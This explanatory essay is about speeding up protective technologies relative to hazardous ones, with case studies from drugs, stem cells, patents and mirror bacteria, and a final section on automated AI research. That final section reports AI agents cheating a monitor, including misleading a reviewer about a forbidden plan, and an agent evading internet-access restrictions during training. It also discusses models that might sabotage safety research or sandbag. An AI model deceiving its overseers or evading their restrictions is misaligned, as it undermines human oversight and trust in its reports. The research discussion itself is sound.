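Companies respond to expected sales, but the size of that response is hard to measure because a good product also creates its own market. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using changes in the American population. They worked out the ages of each drug category's users, then calculated how the potential market would change as the population aged and incomes rose. Drug research doesn't determine how many people turn 60 in a given year, so any link between these changes and new drugs probably runs from the market to the research.

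A draft of the study found that a 1 percent larger market led to about 5 percent more new non-generic drugs. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) used newer data and methods and found an increase of only 0.23 percent. If a market grows by 10 percent, the first figure implies 61 percent more new drugs and the second about 2 percent.

The smaller figure is safer for planning. In Acemoglu and Linn's simplest model, the number of new drugs grows roughly in proportion to the market, a much weaker response than they measured. Dubois and colleagues estimate that each additional drug based on a new chemical requires $2.5 billion of extra revenue, so few philanthropic funders could create enough demand alone.

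Changing government rules may be cheaper. Acemoglu and Linn describe research by the economist Amy Finkelstein on three American policies that made vaccines more profitable. In 1986 the government set up funds to insure some vaccine makers against lawsuits, in 1991 health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare began to pay for flu vaccination. Companies then ran significantly more clinical trials of new vaccines against the diseases these policies covered.

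The timing of demand matters too. Acemoglu and Linn found that new drugs responded to the size of the market five years ahead. Firms have little reason to act much earlier, because a rival could improve on their product before the customers appear. A promise to buy a defence in thirty years' time would probably have little effect for the first twenty. Nobody can count the future buyers of a defence against a hazard with an unknown arrival date, either, the way drug companies could count their future patients. A government could remove some of that uncertainty by committing to buy the defence by a fixed date, whether or not the hazard has arrived.

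### Solar power as a hastened substitute

Governments and companies deliberately sped up the development of solar power, a substitute technology, at first because they worried about running out of fossil fuels and later because of pollution and climate change. Sandberg reports that solar modules followed Wright's law, with the price falling about 20 percent each time the total number shipped doubled.

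If buying modules causes their price to fall, early support achieves the same percentage reduction for much less money. After ten doublings, a module costs about 11 percent of its original price, but the next doubling requires 1,024 times as many modules as the first. The same 20 percent reduction therefore costs about 110 times as much.

However, production and research grew over the same years, so the price curve can't show how much of the fall came from subsidised sales. Solar power is good evidence that a substitute can become competitive after decades of support, but it doesn't show how many years sooner the support made this happen.

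Sandberg also notes that research is most likely to solve a social problem when it improves a standard technical core that already exists. Solar power had one, because engineers could keep improving the same basic panel. A funder can't expect similar results from subsidising a defence that nobody has built. The crash programmes that built the atomic bomb and put people on the Moon started with much less, and Sandberg thinks they probably saved a decade or more. But each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

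### Limiting funds for stem-cell research

In August 2001 the United States limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. The policy provided the first federal money for such research, but scientists had expected fewer conditions, and researchers who wanted to use newer lines had to find other funds.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect by comparing papers that cited 16 core stem cell publications with papers that cited core work on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. Both fields had begun growing quickly in 1998 and seemed equally promising, but the policy affected only stem cell research. If American scientists fell behind foreign ones only in stem cells, the policy was the likely cause.

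American stem-cell output fell by about 51 percent relative to foreign output in 2001 and by 59 percent in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall averaged 29 percent from 2004 to 2007 and was no longer statistically significant by 2007. Scientists at leading universities recovered almost completely, apparently because they found other funding. Americans' output with foreign coauthors also fell less.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They counted 1,847 publications up to 2010 and found that scientists in the United States contributed to 34 percent of them, the same share as for publications on RNA interference.

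The two results conflict less than they seem to. Scientists published only 42 papers on these cells in the five years after the first major study, so even a large early loss barely changes the decade's total. Furman and colleagues also measured American output against foreign output, which exaggerates the American loss if the policy encouraged other countries to do more. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which several people said that American reluctance had given them an opening.

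What matters most to a funder is how long such a policy delays a solution. Suppose American laboratories would otherwise have done a third of the world's work. Losing 51 percent of their output for one year, 59 percent for two years and 29 percent for four years adds up to 2.85 years of American work, or 0.95 years of the world's. The policy would have delayed a discovery in this field by about a year, or less if others made up some of the loss.

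### Displacement

When a policy drives researchers, money or problems out of one place, some of them reappear elsewhere. This *displacement* makes the net change smaller than the direct one. Suppose a country that does 40 percent of the world's research on a problem cuts its work in half. The direct loss is 20 percent of the world's research on that problem, but if other funders and countries replace three quarters of the lost work, the net loss is 5 percent.

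In the stem-cell case, American states provided $250 million in 2007, and research became concentrated in the states that funded it. Scientists also collaborated abroad, working with researchers in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with those in restrictive ones. In the fields that Vakili and colleagues used for comparison, the ratio was 1.5.

Stricter rules had a larger effect within the countries that adopted them. Countries such as Germany, Italy and Japan, where laws or social attitudes limited the research, contributed to 11 percent of embryonic stem-cell papers but 28 percent of other stem-cell papers from the same years. Permissive countries had an unusually large share of embryonic stem-cell papers. National rules can therefore strongly affect where people do research but have little effect on when the world gets the result.

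Grants also displace other research. A scientist who moves to a protective problem usually leaves another one, and the move achieves little if the old problem was just as useful. A funder gains most by recruiting people from work on the hazard, as long as their employers can't easily replace them.

### Ordering inventors to keep quiet

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered about 11,200 applicants to keep their inventions secret, with penalties of up to two years in prison. In November 1945 it lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this common end date to measure the effects of secrecy. Someone who applied in 1941 might have kept quiet for four years, while someone who applied in 1945 did so for only a few months. Gross compared their patents with ordinary ones from the same year and field.

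Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely than those from 1940 to receive a later citation. Most of the difference came from inventions that other people filed three or four years after the original. Inventors who filed after that cited both groups about equally, so secrecy seems to have reduced follow-on work for a few years without making people forget the ideas permanently.

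The orders also seem to have kept ideas from spreading. Gross picked out technical words that first appeared in the titles of patents from these years. Words from the secret patents did not become more common in other patents and in books than words from ordinary patents until 1945. Du Pont's chemical catalogues for 1944 and 1946 contained almost no new terms from secret patents, but by 1949 the difference between secret and ordinary patents had disappeared. Other wartime security measures were in force at the same time, so the patent orders may not be the only cause.

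Firms that had received many secrecy orders in a field were less likely to patent there again, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small firms and for those without government contracts. Gross can't be certain whether the firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents, although he thinks the pattern among small firms points to less research.

A few years' delay could be valuable if a protective technology is nearly ready. But secrecy also withholds results from people working on protection, and it may drive firms out of a field where a funder wants them. The wartime orders also had the force of law, whereas a laboratory that keeps its own results secret cannot compel a rival who makes the same discovery to do likewise.

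### When bans hold

Sandberg reviewed many attempts to ban or restrict technologies and found that none was completely effective. Bans worked best when the technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when one authority could make and enforce the decision. They tended to fail when people could develop the technology cheaply in places that were hard to monitor, when the incentives were strong, and when many parties were involved.

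Nuclear weapons are hard to hide because they require rare materials and specialised plants. The United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but anyone could copy the code. It had more success with online gambling after a 2006 law stopped American banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. The law didn't outlaw the gambling itself, but the payments passed through a few firms that could be made to comply.

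Bans on human reproductive cloning have held mainly because few people want it, and such cases make bans look more effective than they are. A 1995 agreement against blinding laser weapons also had wide support and little opposition, but developers went on to make lasers that dazzle people, which is another form of displacement.

Sandberg observes that banning research is easier than banning use, because most researchers work openly in institutions that obey the law and need funding. This helps anyone who wants to slow work on a research problem, but a ban can also backfire. Drug prohibition greatly reduced scientific research on recreational drugs, but people kept making and using them. If the same happened with a hazardous technology, the ban would mostly stop the people who might have made it safer.

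### The most optimistic actor decides

Even well-meaning people find it hard to hold back from a project when any one of them can pursue it alone. Each has to estimate whether it would do more good than harm, and their estimates will differ. The unilateralist's curse arises because, if everyone acts on their own judgement, the project goes ahead as soon as the most optimistic person thinks it is a good idea.

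Suppose a project would do one unit of net harm, and each actor's estimate of its net benefit has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. An actor goes ahead if the estimate is positive, which happens 16 percent of the time.

| Independent actors | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 20 | 97% |

The five actors share the same values, and none of them is reckless. If they agreed to go ahead only when a majority approved, the chance of going ahead would fall from 58 to 3 percent. Sharing their evidence before deciding would also help, because it would make each actor's estimate more accurate.

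The same rule would be bad for an unglamorous protective project. Suppose each of five funders has a 30 percent chance of backing it, because it has to compete with more exciting proposals. The project goes ahead 83 percent of the time if one funder is enough, but only 16 percent of the time if three have to agree.

The advantage of independent funding disappears if the project isn't protective. Somebody who wrongly believes that a missile shield reduces the risk of war is also the most optimistic of many judges. Before supporting a project alone, a funder should find out why others declined. Their refusal is no reason to stop if they thought the project was dull or too expensive, but it is evidence that the funder may be wrong if they thought it was dangerous.

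### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds proteins from left-handed amino acids, and DNA and RNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Existing life can't evolve into such an organism, but scientists might one day be able to create one.

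Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, that nobody should create mirror bacteria. According to JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from mirror bacteria*, the 38 authors worked in nine countries and published a 300-page technical report alongside the article. Some of them had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

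Adamala and colleagues worry that immune systems might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium, because they recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. The researchers couldn't rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

Nobody can test this directly without creating the hazard. Experiments support part of the argument by showing that mirror proteins don't reliably trigger antibody production. But one of the authors, the biochemist Michael Kay, said there isn't enough information to estimate the risk definitively (IFLScience, *What are mirror bacteria, and are they a threat to humanity*).

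The usual preference for speeding up protection doesn't help much here. Adamala and colleagues think drugs and resistant crops could protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them throughout the natural world. They also reject safeguards that would keep the bacteria from growing outside a laboratory, because these could fail by accident or someone could remove them. If they are right, the exposure period would have no foreseeable end, and the only adequate protection is to prevent anyone from creating the bacteria.

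### Where to draw the line

A ban on everything connected with mirror biology would stop useful research. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, so they could make long-lasting medicines. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended different treatment for different kinds of work:

| Work | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Creating a mirror organism, with or without safeguards | Don't permit or fund it |
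| Making a full mirror genome, or enough mirror proteins to build a cell | Prevent it |
| Buying the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA | Consider monitoring sales |
| Making individual mirror molecules for research or medicine | No new restrictions |
| Building synthetic cells of ordinary handedness | Most of it should continue |
| Studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules | Consider open, international programmes |

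The line depends on how much closer each step brings a mirror bacterium. A single mirror protein brings it only slightly closer and has other uses, while a complete set brings it much closer and has few uses that smaller sets couldn't serve. A mirror bacterium could also be made by more than one route, so Adamala and colleagues wanted several separate obstacles and regular reviews as new routes open up.

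Others would set the limit on research at a different point. A 2025 presentation on the website of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, says that nobody should fund or conduct research aimed at establishing "key enabling technologies" either. The biochemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, objected in *Nature* in 2025 to calls for halting work on mirror molecules. He argued that making a living mirror organism is still far beyond current abilities and that the molecules are worth studying in their own right.

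Ribosomes assemble proteins in cells. A mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins for medicine much more easily than chemists can today, but it would also be one of the most important parts of a mirror cell. This makes it a shared problem in the sense used here, and people who agree about mirror cells can still disagree about whether to work on it.

The critics' estimate of how much research remains also doesn't settle the matter, because work on shared problems reduces it. Suppose a mirror bacterium needs twelve years of research, including eight on problems that drug developers and builders of synthetic cells will solve anyway. If the last four years of work were banned, somebody who ignored the ban would be twelve years from success today, but only four once the shared work was finished.

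The response so far has consisted mostly of discussion and recommendations, none of which bind laboratories that disagree. The *Mirror Bacteria Report* (2024) announced plans for meetings in France, Britain and Singapore during 2025. According to an account quoted in the National Academies presentation, nobody at another conference that year argued that the benefits of creating mirror life outweighed the risks. In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells.

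### Why restraint was easier here

"Confronting risks of mirror life" does much of what a trajectory analysis requires. It names a specific hazard, describes what the hazard depends on, and covers several routes to it. It also considers which related work could safely continue and whether protection could catch up. The weakest part is the timing. "At least a decade" gives a funder no probability for any particular year, and no estimate of how much sooner the hazard would arrive because of work on mirror medicines or synthetic cells.

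Their conclusion was also unusually easy to accept. Only a few scientists had the long-term goal of making mirror bacteria, according to Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*, and one of their main reasons was to produce mirror molecules. Chemists can already make these molecules without the bacteria. Nobody sells mirror bacteria, and no company would lose revenue if scientists never made them.

This is nearly the opposite of the stem-cell case, where many scientists disagreed with the policy, thought the research was highly promising and could get funding elsewhere. Displacement is a smaller problem when the people most likely to do the work have publicly decided against it. A commercial technology would attract new entrants as its market grew, and each would have a financial reason to doubt the warnings.

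Some of these advantages may not last. The work is easier to control now because it is expensive and requires rare skills, but better tools will let more laboratories do it, which will increase the danger of the unilateralist's curse.

The agreement hasn't yet faced a serious test. The authors themselves estimated that nobody could create a mirror bacterium before about 2034, so the absence of one doesn't show that the warning worked. A better test would come if a drug company found that a mirror ribosome made a valuable medicine much cheaper to produce.

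## Applying the method to automated AI research

AI systems already do part of AI research, and the companies that build them want to automate much more of it. *Capability research* makes AI systems better at what they do, while *safety research* makes them less dangerous. The hazardous technology here is AI that makes capability research much faster, and its protective counterpart is AI that does the same for safety research.

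One forecaster who asked which will come first began with two scenarios:

- In 2030 AI makes capability research ten times faster. Safety research depends on new ideas that are hard to check, so it gets a similar speedup only in 2032.
- In 2030 AI helps researchers solve the main safety problems. Capability research is short of computing power, which extra AI workers can't supply, so it speeds up only in 2032.

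A tenfold speedup means that a field makes as much progress in one year as it would in ten years at today's pace. The first scenario has an exposure period of two years. If safety research stayed at today's pace during that period, it would advance by two years while capability research advanced by 20.

### Ranking ten fields

The forecaster spent about a week on the question and did not survey experts. He compared five fields of safety research with five of capability research:

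1. He skimmed papers and AI-written reports on each field, then rated it from 1 to 10 on seven factors. These included the length of its tasks, how easily people can judge the results, and whether labour or computing power is in shorter supply. A high rating means that AI could speed the field up more easily.
2. He asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for ratings and averaged them with his own, which had 62.5 percent of the weight.
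3. He combined the seven ratings into one score. Clear feedback and a low need for computing counted most, at 29 percent each.

| Safety field | Score | Capability field | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Agent scaffolding | 7.35 |
| AI control | 5.78 | Training efficiency | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Data generation | 6.22 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | Post-training | 6.21 |
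| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Pre-training algorithms | 5.37 |
| Average | 5.21 | Average | 6.45 |

*Scaffolding* is software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. *Control* means preventing harm from a model that may be working against its users, *interpretability* means finding out what happens inside a model, and *scalable oversight* means supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check.

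He concluded that most capability fields will reach a tenfold speedup before safety research does. The exception is pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, because its experiments need so much computing power.

Capability fields score higher overall mostly because of feedback, where they average 7.5 and safety fields average 3.4. If safety fields also averaged 7.5 on feedback, the overall gap would shrink from 1.24 points to 0.06. Safety fields score higher on computing power, but doubling the weight of that factor would still leave capability fields slightly ahead.

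The scores give an order but no dates, and nobody knows how many months a one-point difference represents. The forecaster chose the weights himself and was very unsure of them. He also left out how well each field's work can run in parallel and where it has to wait for people. Other forecasts give dates but treat AI research as a single field. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave a 20 percent chance that AI research would be three times faster by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave it 8 percent.

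### What both kinds of research need

To do either kind of research, an AI system has to write code, run experiments and interpret the results with little help. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the alignment side as follows:

- *Empirical research* means designing and running experiments, for example to find out which training method improves a safety score.
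- *Conceptual research* means working out what people should aim for and how to measure it.
- *Direct work* means making a particular system safer, for example by checking its training data.

Cotton-Barratt thinks that the abilities needed for empirical alignment research overlap very heavily with those needed for capability research. Developing them is therefore a shared problem on both critical paths, like gene prediction in the DNA example, and he doesn't consider solving it sooner a priority.

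Deciding what to measure is a step needed mostly for safety research. Someone improving a model's programming can count how many programs work, but a safety researcher may not know which number should go up. AI agents that are good at raising numbers can't help until somebody decides. Cotton-Barratt therefore expects good ways of measuring safety to become more valuable as empirical research is automated.

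The need for human judgement can also limit how much AI speeds up research. In June 2026 Anthropic found that people could no longer review code as fast as its model Claude wrote it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Suppose human judgement takes 20 percent of the time in a capability project and 70 percent in a conceptual safety project. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the capability project becomes about 3.6 times faster overall, while the safety project becomes less than 1.4 times faster.

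### An experiment on ten alignment failures

Where good measures already exist, AI can do some alignment research now. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, described agents that tried to correct ten faults in small AI models. The faults included deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying harmful requests disguised by a trick. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on one fault at a time:

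1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and described it in writing before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model read the code. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks.
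5. The agents read one another's results and tried again.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. For example, raising a model from 40 to 70 percent closes 30 of the 60 missing points, or half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. Shares of 80, 80 and 10 percent have a geometric mean of 40 percent and an ordinary average of 57, so an agent gained little by neglecting one benchmark.

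The agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault, according to Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly lowered a model's scores on knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

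Twenty-eight safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, were also asked for ideas on seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest favoured the agents. The people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Even if 150 methods were equally good, random variation would usually put the highest score more than two standard deviations above the average. Agents are still far cheaper, at roughly $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person.

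Another test had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, try to correct all ten faults in a stronger one, an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the corrected model scored 65 percent on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. The difference between the two models may be larger than these scores indicate, because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on this audit, while the released model's training had wider aims.

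These results show that safety research problems differ widely around the forecaster's average. AI agents can make rapid progress on a problem once people have built and checked a benchmark for it, but they have no benchmark to work with when a failure is new or too rare to measure. Chen and colleagues also expect some failures to appear only when an AI system has worked on a task for days. An agent can fit at most 96 half-hour training runs into 48 hours, but 96 three-day experiments in a row would take more than nine months. The researchers worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

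A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Eight involved misleading the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods reported as best came from cheating, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a future model might try harder.

Anthropic has published the agents' software, and somebody could use much the same code for capability research by replacing the safety benchmarks with harder mathematics problems. The experiment didn't compare safety research with capability research, so it doesn't show which one AI speeds up more.

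### How much faster AI research has become

The best public figures come from Anthropic, and they changed quickly in 2026. The company's safety policy includes a threshold for AI research that doubles the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that this means making progress in one year that would otherwise take two. Automation, and not just more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase.

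| Date in 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports an acceleration of less than two |
| 1 September | Anthropic finds that Claude Mythos 5.1 speeds up research in line with current trends |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the August report, whose private figures imply a factor of 1.97 |
| 9 November | Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold |
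| 10 November | Anthropic declares the threshold met, on the basis of what it expects from future models |

The September judgement comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which also rates the model well below the company's human researchers. The other entries are from Zinner. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that view.

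The last two entries are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. But outsiders can't check the entry about overall progress. Anthropic hasn't published how much acceleration it expects or when, and it kept METR from disclosing forecasts for future models. The company has also admitted to sometimes recognising a significant acceleration only after it happened.

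None of these figures separates safety research from capability research. If overall progress has doubled, safety research might have sped up by a factor of three or hardly at all. How the speedup is divided between the two affects which technology develops first more than whether the total is 1.97 or 2.

### The case for steering

Automation changes the share of research effort that safety requires. Suppose a company needs one unit of safety research for every four units of capability research, and people do all the work. Safety then takes 20 percent of the effort. If AI makes capability research ten times as productive but safety research only twice as productive, safety needs 56 percent of the effort to keep the same balance. If the two numbers are reversed, it needs less than 5 percent. A company that would devote 20 percent of its effort to safety may refuse to devote 56 percent.

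This imbalance may be most dangerous when AI is somewhat more capable than people. At that stage, AI might greatly speed up fields with clear measures of success while others lag behind. Less capable systems have fewer ways to cause a catastrophe, and much more capable ones may be able to automate every field.

The philosopher Carlsmith argues that people should try extremely hard to automate alignment research. If AI makes capability research much faster while safety still depends on slow and scarce human experts, he thinks those experts probably won't have enough time. He proposes aiming first for AI that does alignment research at least as well as the best people. This should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, and the AI could help with the remaining work.

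Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He would use large amounts of it to test ways of supervising AI, and then use those methods to automate conceptual research. An earlier study gives him some support. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They report that the agents outperformed human researchers.

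Carlsmith and Cotton-Barratt disagree less than they seem to. Both expect automated experiments to be useful, but Cotton-Barratt thinks they will arrive anyway as a by-product of capability research. He would rather speed up the automation of conceptual research, for example by collecting training data and building benchmarks, though he describes this as "somewhat fraught".

### The case against speeding up conceptual reasoning

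Critics reply that conceptual reasoning is a bottleneck for capability research too. Today's AI systems are bad at messy questions without a known answer, and capability researchers face many of these when deciding which experiments to run. A method that makes a model better at philosophy might also improve its judgement about research. The prompt "let's think step by step", which once looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers, helped inspire the training of much more capable reasoning models. Others raised the same concern about RLHF.

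The critics also point out a tension in the position of some opponents, who say that improving conceptual reasoning is feasible and that AI companies are neglecting it, but also that the work wouldn't advance capabilities because companies have already tried everything easy. If the companies have neglected something feasible and useful to them, outsiders who develop it will probably speed them up.

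Bringing powerful AI forward also leaves less time for work that may take years however clever AI becomes. This includes campaigning for a pause, developing ways to verify one, and some serial research.

Finally, better reasoning doesn't make an AI system trustworthy. A model that secretly opposed its users could do excellent philosophy and still sabotage safety research, or pretend to be less able than it is. Carlsmith considers this a very serious way his plan could fail. Even an honest model's work may be hard to judge, since human experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Critics conclude that more capable models will probably have the missing skill anyway, and that money is better spent on making those models trustworthy.

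The critics' argument is strongest against training that improves reasoning in general, and much weaker against a new test for deception, which gives agents a goal to work toward without making them better at research. Some safety measures will still have commercial value, because customers also want models that are honest and follow instructions.

### Pauses and pacing

Slowing capability research is the other way to change the order. OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. *Path to Astra* says the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until the 28th. In September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

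OpenAI paused in response to security failures, so these pauses are only a rough test of whether slowing a hazard lets protection catch up. A pause by one company can delay the hazard only if that company is ahead, and by no more than its lead. If OpenAI is a week ahead of its nearest rival, pausing for two weeks delays the hazard by one week. Pausing tool use also stops safety researchers from using those models as agents, so a broad pause can slow protection too.

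The pauses don't seem to have left OpenAI far behind. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that by November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Anthropic's newest model on one index of general capability. But nobody outside OpenAI knows when that model would have been ready without the pauses, or whether safety research advanced during them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to pace its progress. Anthropic agreed to host outside evaluators inside the company, but it won't slow down alone, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In its filing to list on the stock market, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals if it didn't use AI to improve AI. The company had argued in June that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, and proposed a system that several laboratories and countries could verify.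 Until others join, Amodei's call has no obvious effect on the order in which technologies develop.

A laboratory has an easier option that needs no agreement with rivals. It can reserve each new model for safety research for the first month. If the model makes safety research ten times faster, that month produces as much safety research as ten months at today's pace. But the laboratory's own capability work is delayed by a month, which could let a rival catch up.

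### Which unknowns matter for the choice

Only a few of the inputs to this decision are measurements.

| Input | Basis | Finding that would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents can improve scores on known alignment failures | Measured for ten failures | The gains disappear after further training |
| Research at Anthropic was almost twice as fast by mid-2026 | Calculated from private company data | Most of the gain was in safety research |
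| Capability research will be automated first | One forecaster's ratings | Timed trials find larger speedups in safety fields |
| Better conceptual reasoning also speeds up capability research | Argument and a few past cases | A method improves safety research alone |
| Pauses give safety research time to catch up | Guess | Safety work continues while capability work stops |

A funder who can afford only one of two projects could use the fourth row to choose between them. In the first scenario, capability research speeds up in 2030 and safety research in 2032. One project, creating new safety benchmarks, would bring the safety speedup forward by one year, with a coupling of 0.1. The other, improving conceptual reasoning, would bring it forward by two years, with a coupling of 0.75. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured either coupling.

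The benchmarks would cut the exposure period from 2 years to 1.1, and conceptual reasoning would cut it to 1.5. Conceptual reasoning would also bring the hazard forward by a year and a half, compared with about five weeks for the benchmarks. Conceptual reasoning would shorten the exposure period more than the benchmarks would only if its coupling were below 0.55.

A small experiment could reduce this uncertainty before anyone pays for the larger project. Researchers could train a modest model to reason better about conceptual questions, then give the original and the improved version the same set of safety and capability research tasks. If the improved version gained as much on the capability tasks as on the safety tasks, the funder should choose the benchmarks.
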